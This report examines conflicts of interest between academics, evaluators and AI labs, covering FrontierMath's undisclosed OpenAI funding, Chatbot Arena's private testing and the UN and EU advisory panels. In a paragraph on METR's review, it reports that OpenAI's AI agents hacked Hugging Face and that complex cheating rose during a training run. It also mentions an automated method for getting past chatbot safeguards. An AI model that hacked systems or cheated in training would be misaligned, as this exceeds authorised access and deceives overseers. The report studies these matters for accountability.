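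In the previous year's survey, announced in *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, 85 percent of researchers named funding as their greatest challenge and 60 percent had trouble getting data. Nearly 70 percent reported threats to their safety or security. The 2026 figure of 55 percent concerns whether safety was getting worse, so the lower number does not show that conditions improved. Neither figure measures retaliation by AI labs. The coalition blames political actors as well as companies, but it reports that large labs have sent aggressive subpoenas to small nonprofits.

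Neither announcement includes the number of researchers who avoided a subject for fear of a company. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026), by the research organisation Ithaka S+R, shows how a survey could measure this. Ithaka S+R received responses from 4,003 researchers at American academic institutions, 20 percent of whom had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies. The figure was 29 percent in states with laws on "divisive concepts" or similar subjects, so it must have been below 20 percent elsewhere. This comparison makes the answers more convincing, since any effect should be strongest where the laws apply. A survey about AI labs could similarly compare academics with and without ties to the labs.

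### Jobs that academics might want

Stephen Casper, the Harvard professor who has vowed never to work for a big technology company, told Tiku that just knowing that companies are hiring can narrow what academics study and what policies they recommend, even if they never take a job there. He described interest in Anthropic among his former MIT colleagues, which doesn't show that any of them changed their research. But a job in industry is a realistic prospect for young researchers. According to 爱范儿, about 71 percent of new AI PhDs went to companies of all kinds in 2022, up from 41 percent in 2011.

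Casper's pledge also appears in his biography on the Harvard Kennedy School website, along with a statement that he has never signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids the signer to criticise a company. He told Tiku that a friend who works on Capitol Hill inspired the pledge by claiming that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. If the friend is right, the pledge could reduce Casper's influence as well as his income. He would still accept lab money indirectly, and he compared avoiding every questionable source to being a fish that doesn't want to swim in water.

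Casper criticized the companies before he made the pledge. AI Frontiers' *Stephen Casper* lists an essay he published in April 2025 on the corporate capture of AI research. Shapira, who interviewed him, describes him as an advocate of taxes and regulation to keep frontier labs in check. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave him a fellowship when he was a doctoral student, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). His account of his colleagues may be accurate, but it supports a case he was already making.

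Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas explained in the online publication Lawfare why they decided against working at the labs. They acknowledge what labs can offer, pointing out that for each day the median OpenAI researcher works, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work. They call the growing concentration of AI expertise the "Silicon Tower", and warn that society could lose the knowledge it needs to govern the labs as professors and students leave universities. Both have a personal stake in the argument because it defends their career choice. Their essay is better evidence of what academics give up by refusing a lab job than of how often people keep quiet in the hope of getting one.

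University leaders have a different interest, because they want to keep their staff. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, has said she worries about losing professors to the labs. She mentioned computing power, data and the prospect of the companies listing their shares on the stock market, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

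### Papers that companies did not allow

Testimony about suppressed work is scarcer and harder to check. The most direct account comes from Brad Carson, who described former academics whose new employers blocked their policy papers. He compared them to a scientist at Exxon who wants to write freely about climate change. He did not really blame the companies, because he said telling the truth is not their business, but he considered the result a loss to society.

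Carson says he received the papers themselves, which makes his account stronger than a rumour. But he gave no titles, dates or numbers, and a company could block a paper for reasons other than embarrassment, such as protecting trade secrets. Employees wrote these papers, and a lab has less control over a professor who only receives a grant, though a professor on leave at the company may be in the same position as Carson's contacts.

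Carson also uses money from an AI company to campaign for stricter rules on AI. He co-founded Public First Action, a nonprofit that said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million and barred it from using the money to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). The nonprofit is tied to a network of political committees that spend on elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave that network $1 million. OpenAI's president and investors back the network's main rival.

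The claim that companies silence experts helps Carson's campaign for regulation. He named no firms, so it is unclear whether he means Anthropic, its competitors or other technology companies.

The evidence from social media companies is firmer. Tiku notes that employees of platforms such as Facebook and YouTube have alleged that their employers withheld research on possible harm to users from the public, or have leaked evidence of it. Those cases also involved company staff rather than university researchers.

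A company can discourage some research without blocking a paper. Pamela Mishkin, who left OpenAI in May 2026, told Tiku that AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which AI replaces every worker. She thinks they give too little attention to other effects, such as worse jobs or employers using AI to justify restructuring. She was criticizing research inside the companies, but academics who depend on company data could end up with the same priorities.

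### A keynote that sounded like a threat

In a speech at the 2026 CSCW conference on how people use technology to work together, Google DeepMind scientist Meredith Ringel Morris argued that scholars of human-computer interaction must adapt to a future led by frontier labs or be left behind. Prochaska (2026) felt pressured by the speech and described it in *Industrial Illusions* as an "implied threat" that researchers who did not work on AI would cease to matter. He also believed that Morris meant well. She had set out to be provocative and had belonged to the CSCW community for decades.

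Prochaska has an interest in the dispute because Morris urged his field to change. He doubts that researchers would gain much by following the labs' agenda, since companies now offer the field few jobs and little sponsorship. If he is right, the hope of a job should influence researchers less in his field than in machine learning.

Prochaska also counted papers at CSCW and at CHI, a larger conference on human-computer interaction. From 2023 to 2026, the share of papers focused on AI rose from about 19 to 42 percent at CHI and from 19 to 31 percent at CSCW. The share of those papers that took a critical stance rose from 7 to 13 percent at CHI and stayed at about 24 percent at CSCW.

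| Share of all papers | CHI 2023 | CHI 2026 | CSCW 2023 | CSCW 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of AI | 1% | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| About AI but not critical | 18% | 37% | 14% | 24% |

Prochaska suspects that companies' influence mainly increases the amount of positive or neutral research on AI. Such research grew at both CHI and CSCW, and it made up a larger share of papers at CHI, which received $50,000 from Google, than at CSCW, which received less than $10,000 from DeepMind. But the share of critical papers at CHI roughly quadrupled, while the share of other AI papers doubled. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which sponsorship drives out criticism.

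The counts are rough. Prochaska used AI to classify the papers from their titles and abstracts and urged readers to treat the results with scepticism.

### Better research and the labs' assurances

Academics who work with labs tend to talk about what the companies' resources make possible, as Anca Dragan did on joining Google DeepMind. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, told The Information, as relayed by 张, that in an ideal cycle academics gain technical experience in companies, then return to teach what they have learned. He also warned that a company's resources are hard to give up. Professors who use those resources to improve their research can therefore become more dependent on the company.

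Few academics with ties to AI labs appear to have said publicly whether those labs constrained them. Nathan Walker at Rutgers is a partial exception. His own lab's website states that his consulting for OpenAI created no conflict with the lab's work. David Evan Harris, a public scholar at Berkeley, is more wary. According to CITRIS's *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?*, he thinks companies can steer attention towards certain areas even if they censor nothing, and he advises readers to scrutinise a company's motives when its staff write papers with academics.

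Companies sometimes see personal accounts before the public does. Carlsmith (2025) explained his move from a charitable funder to an AI lab in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He shared the post with both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He told readers he had shared it, and there is no sign that Anthropic changed anything. If an academic did the same without telling readers, the account would be less reliable.

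The labs say they want to inform the public. On its *Economics* web page, Anthropic's research team promises reliable data to guide policy. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, has said his team weighs the public costs of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). His team is investigating whether the company can direct its technology towards helping workers rather than replacing them, and he said he did not know if this was possible.

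Google and OpenAI made similar points in Tiku's article. A Google spokesperson said that decision makers need more research and data. The company had just published a report finding that AI was helping workers, not replacing them. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, has written that his team publishes quickly so that policymakers can act in time.

Of these companies, only Anthropic directly addressed unwelcome findings. Jack Clark said its research was useful even if it reflected badly on AI, but he did not promise to publish every study. Molly Kinder, an outside researcher who studies AI and work, told Tiku that Anthropic had openly shared data on how people use Claude. However, an outsider would need a list of the studies a lab started, as well as those it published, to find out whether it withholds unwelcome findings.

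### What people cannot or will not report

People can be influenced without knowing it, so an honest denial is weak evidence that they weren't. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* notes that philosophers funded by OpenAI may be entirely sincere. If the company chose them because they already held convenient views, they could truthfully say that nobody had pressured them.

Some people recognise an influence only years later. In an open letter, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He said he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" until the release of ChatGPT made the contradiction too much for him. A survey taken before then would probably have missed this influence. Bengio was describing attachment to his work rather than company money, and he told the story while urging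 researchers to leave frontier labs.

Researchers' testimony can understate the pressure because some who know about it stay silent. An academic who dropped an awkward study to protect a possible job has little reason to say so, and one who has signed a non-disparagement agreement may not be free to. Testimony can also exaggerate the pressure. A critic whom a lab refused access may think their criticism was the reason, even if the lab turned down most applicants.

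Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 academics have ties to labs and 100 of them, or 10 percent, have dropped a project to avoid giving offence. If 20 of those 100 answer a survey, along with 450 of the others, only 4 percent of respondents will report a dropped project. If a group that campaigns for independence runs the survey, it might hear from 80 of the 100 and only 180 of the others, and the figure would be 31 percent.

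Survey researchers can use a list experiment to make people less afraid to answer. A random half of respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have dropped a project to avoid offending an AI company". If the average answer is 2.0 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, about 10 percent of people have dropped a project, although no individual has admitted it. The method needs a large sample, and it would still miss academics who do not realise why they lost interest in a question.

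## Academics who evaluate the labs they have ties to

Some of the people who test and rank frontier models have financial or professional ties to the companies that build them. The best-known cases include details that surveys and audits of papers miss, such as who knew about a contract and when they found out. A well-documented case can show that a failure happened and how, but not how common such failures are, because outsiders tend to hear about a tie only when something has gone wrong or someone prominent is involved.

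### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the nonprofit research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. To prevent leaks, Epoch had them sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email each other about the problems. Many of them did not know that OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of it.

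Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned them and had the solutions. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch announces FrontierMath. It has asked OpenAI for permission to name the company as its funder, and the paper does not mention OpenAI |
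| December 2024 | OpenAI announces its o3 model and reports a score of about 25 percent on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2 percent. Epoch adds a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support |
| January 2025 | A post on the internet forum LessWrong criticises the secrecy. Epoch apologises and then publishes the terms of the agreement |
| April 2025 | Epoch tests the released version of o3 itself and reports a score of about 10 percent |

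Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in the comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to the problems. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that a lab was paying, and it had not named the lab.

Epoch's later statement puts more of the responsibility on Epoch. The contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could publicly name the company, but it did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are consistent if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not identify it. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor about the unnamed sponsor before they started work.

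The mathematicians' own conflict of interest was unusual. People who do not know that a lab is paying them can hardly slant their work in its favour, but they also cannot refuse the money or declare it. Disclosure rules assume that authors know who is paying them, yet the LessWrong post suggests that even some of the paper's named authors did not know about the funding.

OpenAI had agreed verbally, but not in writing, not to train models on the problems, and it denied having used them to guide the development of o1 or o3. Commenters on the post pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by running many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because outsiders could not check whether the company had kept it.

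Epoch's main remedy was a holdout set of problems that it would keep back so that OpenAI could not prepare for them. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said the organisation was still developing it. Epoch then announced that the set would contain 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called this an illusion, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. He also predicted that Epoch would never get to assess o3 independently. Epoch's April test suggests that this prediction was too pessimistic, although the test was not the holdout test that Glazer had planned. OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 on an earlier and smaller set of problems, probably with more computing power, so the gap between 10 and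 25 percent is not evidence of cheating.

Epoch later adopted a better arrangement for Tier 4, its hardest problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch keeps the other 20 and their solutions to itself. Over two attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 3 of the 28 problems the company had seen (11 percent) and 5 of the 20 it had not (25 percent). If access had given OpenAI a large advantage, the model should have done better on the first group. With so few problems, a small advantage could still have gone unnoticed.

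The page for the current version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. It also reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 147 problems, 42 percent of the total, because of errors that no conflict-of-interest disclosure would have revealed. Wrong official answers can be used to check for leaks, since a model that gave the same wrong answer might well have been exposed to it before.

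Epoch AI still works for the labs it evaluates. Its *Funders* page lists a 2026 data audit of FrontierMath for OpenAI and evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data agreements with industry. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a financial interest in the industry whose progress it measures. Epoch now discloses all this on one page, but in November 2024 readers could not have learned who paid for FrontierMath.

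### The chatbot ranking that became a company

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type in a request, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Labs regularly cite the resulting ranking when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

Two postdoctoral researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, turned the project into a company in April 2025 with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had advised it. The company, now called Arena, began selling detailed evaluations to labs and other businesses that September. By June 2026 its annualized revenue was $100 million.

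Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. The University of California's investment arm co-led that funding round, so the university where the ranking began also gains if the company does well. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

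The main criticism of the ranking appeared the month the company was founded. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of their models before a release. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. A company could publish only the score of its best version.

The big labs also received more data about what voters like. Google's models took part in 19 percent of the comparisons and OpenAI's in 20 percent, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared about 30 percent. Arena's operators had quietly retired 205 models but listed only 47 as retired.

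The critics had a conflict of interest too. Several of them worked for Cohere, a company whose models appear in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rival models. They disclosed this in the introduction. The team also included academics from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other universities. One was Sanmi Koyejo, who in 2026 took a position at Meta, one of the labs the study criticised.

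The operators answered point by point in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The table compares the main criticisms with their replies.

| Criticism | Reply | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|
| Some companies privately tested many versions and could withhold poor scores | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any company could do the same if there was capacity | Both sides agree that the private tests took place |
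| Fully open-source models received only about 9 percent of the data | Open models received 40.9 percent | The reply also counts open-weight models. By the critics' own figures, the two groups together received 38.6 percent |
| A model trained on more Arena data won about twice as often in a test | The test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, not Arena's voters | The reply is fair, and the gain in the real ranking is unknown |
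| Picking the best of many versions could add 100 points or more to a score | The figure came from a simulation with arbitrary settings. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests, and it fades | The size depends on how noisy the scores are and how long voting continues |

The last dispute is partly about statistics. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and random error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. The operators are right that this advantage disappears as new people vote on the released model.

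But some versions may be better at winning votes than others. A company that tries 27 different personalities may find one that Arena's visitors particularly enjoy, and new votes will not remove that advantage. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators consider it a good thing if private testing helps companies build models that millions of people prefer. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that their first reply avoided what he considered the central issue, that companies had an incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best.

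The operators changed some practices. They said they would clearly mark retired models. They also said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, they would label the released model's score provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes. They did not adopt the critics' proposals to publish every private score and limit the number of private versions.

In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for a version of Llama 4 that it had not released. Arena later tightened another of its rules. The current rules, last updated in April 2026, require a company to confirm in writing that a model it submits before release is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if it is not public within two weeks of the score.

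Payments from labs cannot explain the practices that Singh and colleagues criticised, because Arena did not sell evaluations until months later. But the academics who ran the project already depended on labs, because they needed the companies to take part in order to rank the best models. An earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed a company to withdraw an unreleased model from testing and promised the company a sample of up to 20 percent of the votes. Such terms help attract companies even without payment.

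The financial conflict has since grown. In October 2026 Arena described itself as a neutral third party and introduced a ranking of how well models follow their users' intentions. Several OpenAI models were near the top, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. OpenAI is a customer of Arena, but its models' high positions are not evidence of favouritism, because the models may have behaved better. To look for favouritism, an outsider would need to know how much each lab pays Arena and whether a lab's models change position after the lab becomes a customer.

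### Zico Kolter's overlapping roles

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. The following month he became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model until OpenAI has dealt with the committee's concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Kolter remained on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. He also gained the right to observe meetings of the company's own board, which he did not join.

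Kolter is also a co-founder and the chief scientist of Gray Swan, which tests AI models for security weaknesses. OpenAI mentioned his work for Gray Swan when it announced his appointment. The connection became more significant when OpenAI used Gray Swan's platform to test o3-mini, a model it released in January 2025, because Gray Swan was now providing evidence about a model from the lab whose safety decisions Kolter's committee oversaw.

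The direction of any bias is hard to predict. Gray Swan might lose business if Kolter's committee angered OpenAI, but it might gain some if the committee demanded more testing. Kolter has also published work that embarrassed the labs, including an automated method, which he and his colleagues released in 2023, for getting past the safeguards of ChatGPT and other leading chatbots. His expertise in breaking safeguards is a good reason to want him on the committee, and few people have it without ties to the industry.

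OpenAI has said that its independent directors hold no equity in the company. The size of any stake Kolter has in Gray Swan does not appear to be public. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, but did not explain how the policy would apply to a director whose other company does work for OpenAI. There also appears to be no published rule on whether Kolter must step aside when the committee considers Gray Swan's results.

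Kolter has declined to say whether the committee has ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore know about his ties but cannot see the decisions those ties might affect, whereas in the FrontierMath case they eventually learned about both the tie and the work. Publishing a recusal rule and recording when he followed it would reveal little about OpenAI's models.

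### An author who left for Google

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows how researchers can handle a new tie while a project is under way. A team led mainly from universities scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

Kevin Klyman of Stanford, one of the lead authors, took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies in the index. A note on the first page gives the month he started and says the team had finalised every score before then. He had no further involvement in the project, and his co-author Rishi Bommasani reviewed his contributions.

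The three-sentence note covers most of what a reader would want to know, but not when Klyman and Google began discussing the job. If they were already talking while he was scoring companies, he had a conflict of interest before October. Bommasani's review offers some protection against this, though an outsider would have been more independent than a co-author.

The scores give no obvious reason for suspicion. Google's fell by 6 points from the previous year, compared with 5 for Anthropic and 14 for OpenAI. Readers can also check the index more easily than a general judgment about a company, because it consists of 100 questions about what each company has disclosed.

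### Whether free credits compromise an evaluator

Some nonprofit evaluators have stricter rules about lab money than most universities do. METR, which studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems, has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that frontier lab employees make or direct. But it does use what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models.

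AVERI, the auditing institute run by Miles Brundage, similarly refuses cash from frontier labs and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

In August 2026 AVERI announced that it had tested one of Google's Gemini models on a secure computer, without letting Google see the questions. When someone asked on social media whether Google DeepMind had paid, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation for the work.

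Free credits from an AI lab are easiest to defend when an evaluator uses them to test that lab's own models, much as a reviewer tests a car lent by its maker. The credits cannot be spent on personal expenses, and without them a charity would have to use donated money to pay the lab it was investigating.

Free credits from a lab are harder to defend when the evaluator uses them for other work. METR says it uses its tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Suppose a lab gives an evaluator $1 million in credits, and the evaluator spends $200,000 of them on testing the lab's models and the other $800,000 on programming and research that it would otherwise have paid for. The evaluator can then put the $800,000 it saved towards salaries, so this part of the gift is worth as much as cash.

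Either use of the credits can make an evaluator dependent on a lab, which might withdraw them after a critical report. Evaluators could reduce this risk by publishing the value of the credits they receive from each company, paying for routine work themselves and negotiating credits that a lab cannot cancel early. These measures would also suit a university laboratory, which may have no policy on credits.

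Labs can also influence an evaluation through its terms, even when the evaluator refuses their money. In July 2026 investigators from METR, which refused OpenAI's money, agreed with the company on the scope of a review into how its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. This omission was important because OpenAI itself reported that complex cheating had increased during a relevant training run.

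AVERI tested Gemini and gave Google a confidential report, but neither published a safety score. This was reasonable because the purpose was to try out the method. Still, although the public learned that an independent test was possible, it didn't learn how the model had performed.

Brundage has suggested funding audits on a larger scale through pooled industry money, or letting the audited company pay without choosing its auditor. He was most confident that any explicit policy would be better than a gradual drift towards lab money and weak standards, and he cited financial auditing as a warning.

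### The network behind independent evaluators

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, November 2026) argues that refusing lab money may not be enough to make evaluators independent if their other donors have a stake in the labs. The paper directs this argument at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The forum had published an open letter that set conditions for evaluators working inside labs, including that they be "meaningfully independent".

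Bak-Coleman traced money and staff between AI companies, charities and the forum's members. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support many of the evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. People also move between the three kinds of organisation. Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI, a university research centre and one of the charities.

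METR's test for conflicts of interest among its staff is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". In his essay, Bak-Coleman applies this test to whole organisations and their funders, and asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of the AI labs. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that some former lab employees have sold theirs. He thinks these replies miss the point, because public trust depends more on the overall structure than on anyone's personal conduct.

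He makes a good case that these organisations are less separate from the industry than the word "independent" implies. He has not shown that the connections changed any evaluation, and he does not claim to. The essay also treats very different connections alike. A grant from a charity whose donor owns AI shares is a weaker tie than a salary from a lab. A charity that fears catastrophe may also reward evaluators for finding dangers that a lab would prefer to play down. Bero and Grundy's second test is whether an interest pushes judgment in a predictable direction, and by that test the charity's money is harder to classify than a lab's.

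Shared donors could still lead evaluators to neglect everyday harms, a concern the Coalition for Independent Technology Research has raised about research funding more generally. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, criticise current plans for independent evaluation on similar grounds. They want evaluators to examine how organisations use AI in practice as well as catastrophic risks from frontier models. Two of them work for Humane Intelligence, which could gain from a broader market for evaluations.

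Kalkar and colleagues also argue that a lab controls the terms whether it invites evaluators in or pays them, and they recommend separating the people who pay for an evaluation from those who carry it out. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to employees', and disagreements over what the evaluators may publish soon followed. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, so regulators there will have to decide which of these ties an auditor may have.

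## Academics who advise governments while tied to labs

Governments that appoint academics to advise them on AI have to decide which ties to AI labs to accept. Two large advisory panels, one for the United Nations and one for the European Union, began work in 2026 under different rules. An employee of an AI company can join the UN's panel but not the EU's. The EU publishes panel members' declarations of interest, while the UN has published short biographies of its panel members but no declarations.

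### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025 to review research each year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and requires members to keep their disclosures up to date. An earlier draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, although it explicitly covered perceived ones.

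The Assembly called for donations to the panel to be public but did not require members' disclosures to be public. It also set no procedure for dealing with a member who has a conflict. UN employees cannot join, and no more than two members can share a nationality or affiliation, but the rules do not exclude people who work for AI companies.

The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists several who work for large technology companies. Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of the software company Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.

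Most of the others are academics. Their biographies mention some companies they founded, but no consulting fees, shares or grants from AI companies. Readers can therefore see the closest ties but not the looser ones that are more common among academics.

The UN General Assembly approved the members of its artificial intelligence panel in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), Ukraine had serious reservations about the Russian nominee because of his links to a state-owned bank, a conflict of interest involving a government rather than a lab. The UK asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

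The United Nations describes the panel's members as "independent of any government, company or institution". The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) explains this independence more narrowly. Members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. A research director at Meta can keep that promise and still depend on Meta for a salary. Under the Davis and Stark definition, that salary creates a conflict even if nobody gives instructions.

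A week after the panel's report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not established its independence. They noted that the report lists the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector) but gives no amounts or conditions. It also contains no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that none of this was evidence that companies had captured the panel.

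Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the panel's evidence would apply even if no member had ties to a company. The panel warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Yet the critics say its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them, and that it does not explain how it corrected for this. They also objected that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The panel may have had good reasons for that emphasis, but readers cannot judge them without knowing how it chose its priorities.

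Haste may explain some of these gaps. The panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to produce the report. Oweke, who previously represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel also had to write its own rules because governments could not agree on detailed ones. But publishing the declarations should not have taken long, since members had to disclose their interests before their appointment.

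The critics disclosed that one of them, Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it had received a grant from the Omidyar Network, which also supports the panel.

### How older scientific bodies handle interests

Tucker and colleagues compared the UN panel with three established bodies:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database, so a journalist can check whether someone advising on a drug has worked for its manufacturer.
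- The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, which gives outsiders a chance to object before the experts have given their advice.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them. Outsiders have to trust the committee's judgment.

Members may be more candid about shares or job offers if only a committee sees their declarations, but confidentiality would suit AI poorly because public records probably miss most company funding and outsiders have few other ways to check. Tucker and colleagues recommend full public declarations, a standing committee and recusal rules for the UN panel. They also want donors to pay into a common fund, so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work.

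The IPCC has another advantage over the AI panel. Its member governments decide its conflict-of-interest policy in plenary, as Oweke notes, whereas the AI panel's leaders have to write the rules that will apply to themselves and their colleagues.

### The European Union panel

Members of the EU's scientific panel have more direct power over companies than members of the UN's. The panel's 60 experts, appointed in June 2026, advise the European Commission on enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They can issue a formal alert that a model may pose a risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

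*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the main rules on independence. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) adds a detailed declaration form. The table compares both documents with the UN's founding resolution.

| Subject | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of AI companies | Can join | Cannot join |
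| Company support for research | Must disclose it if it may affect impartiality | Must declare any from the past five years, including support for their institution |
| Shares | Must disclose them if they may affect impartiality | Must declare holdings above €10,000 or with at least 5 percent of the votes |
| Interests of close family | Not mentioned | Must declare any that could seem to undermine independence |
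| Publication of declarations | Not required | Required |
| Response to a conflict | Not specified | Rejection, exclusion from some of the work or abstention |

The Commission had considered a stricter rule. Its draft stated that experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in an AI provider, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which welcomed the draft in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported significant changes on conflicts of interest in the final version. A professor with $20,000 of shares in a lab, who would have been ineligible under the draft, now has to declare the shares, and the Commission decides whether they matter.

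The final regulation bars experts from having a contract with an AI provider if the contract could affect their independence. Some qualification is necessary, because anyone who subscribes to a chatbot has a contract with its provider. But this one leaves the eligibility of many academics unclear. A paid consultant for OpenAI is surely ineligible, but a professor who has accepted the terms for free research credits might be eligible. An unrestricted gift to a university creates no contract between the company and the professor, so it would not automatically disqualify anyone.

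The declaration form covers most of the ties that journals ask about and several that they often miss. It includes unpaid posts, non-monetary support such as computing power, and testimony given on behalf of a company. Members must also report upcoming activities, which should include a job they have agreed to take. The question about research support applies to an expert's "research entity". If that means the whole university, everyone at Oxford would have to declare OpenAI's support for the university even if none of it reached them, which would reveal little about the individual expert.

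Declaring an interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. Miles Brundage, for example, is a member of the panel, although his auditing institute, AVERI, accepts free credits from AI companies. The form asks about such support, and the Commission can decide whether to keep a member off particular tasks.

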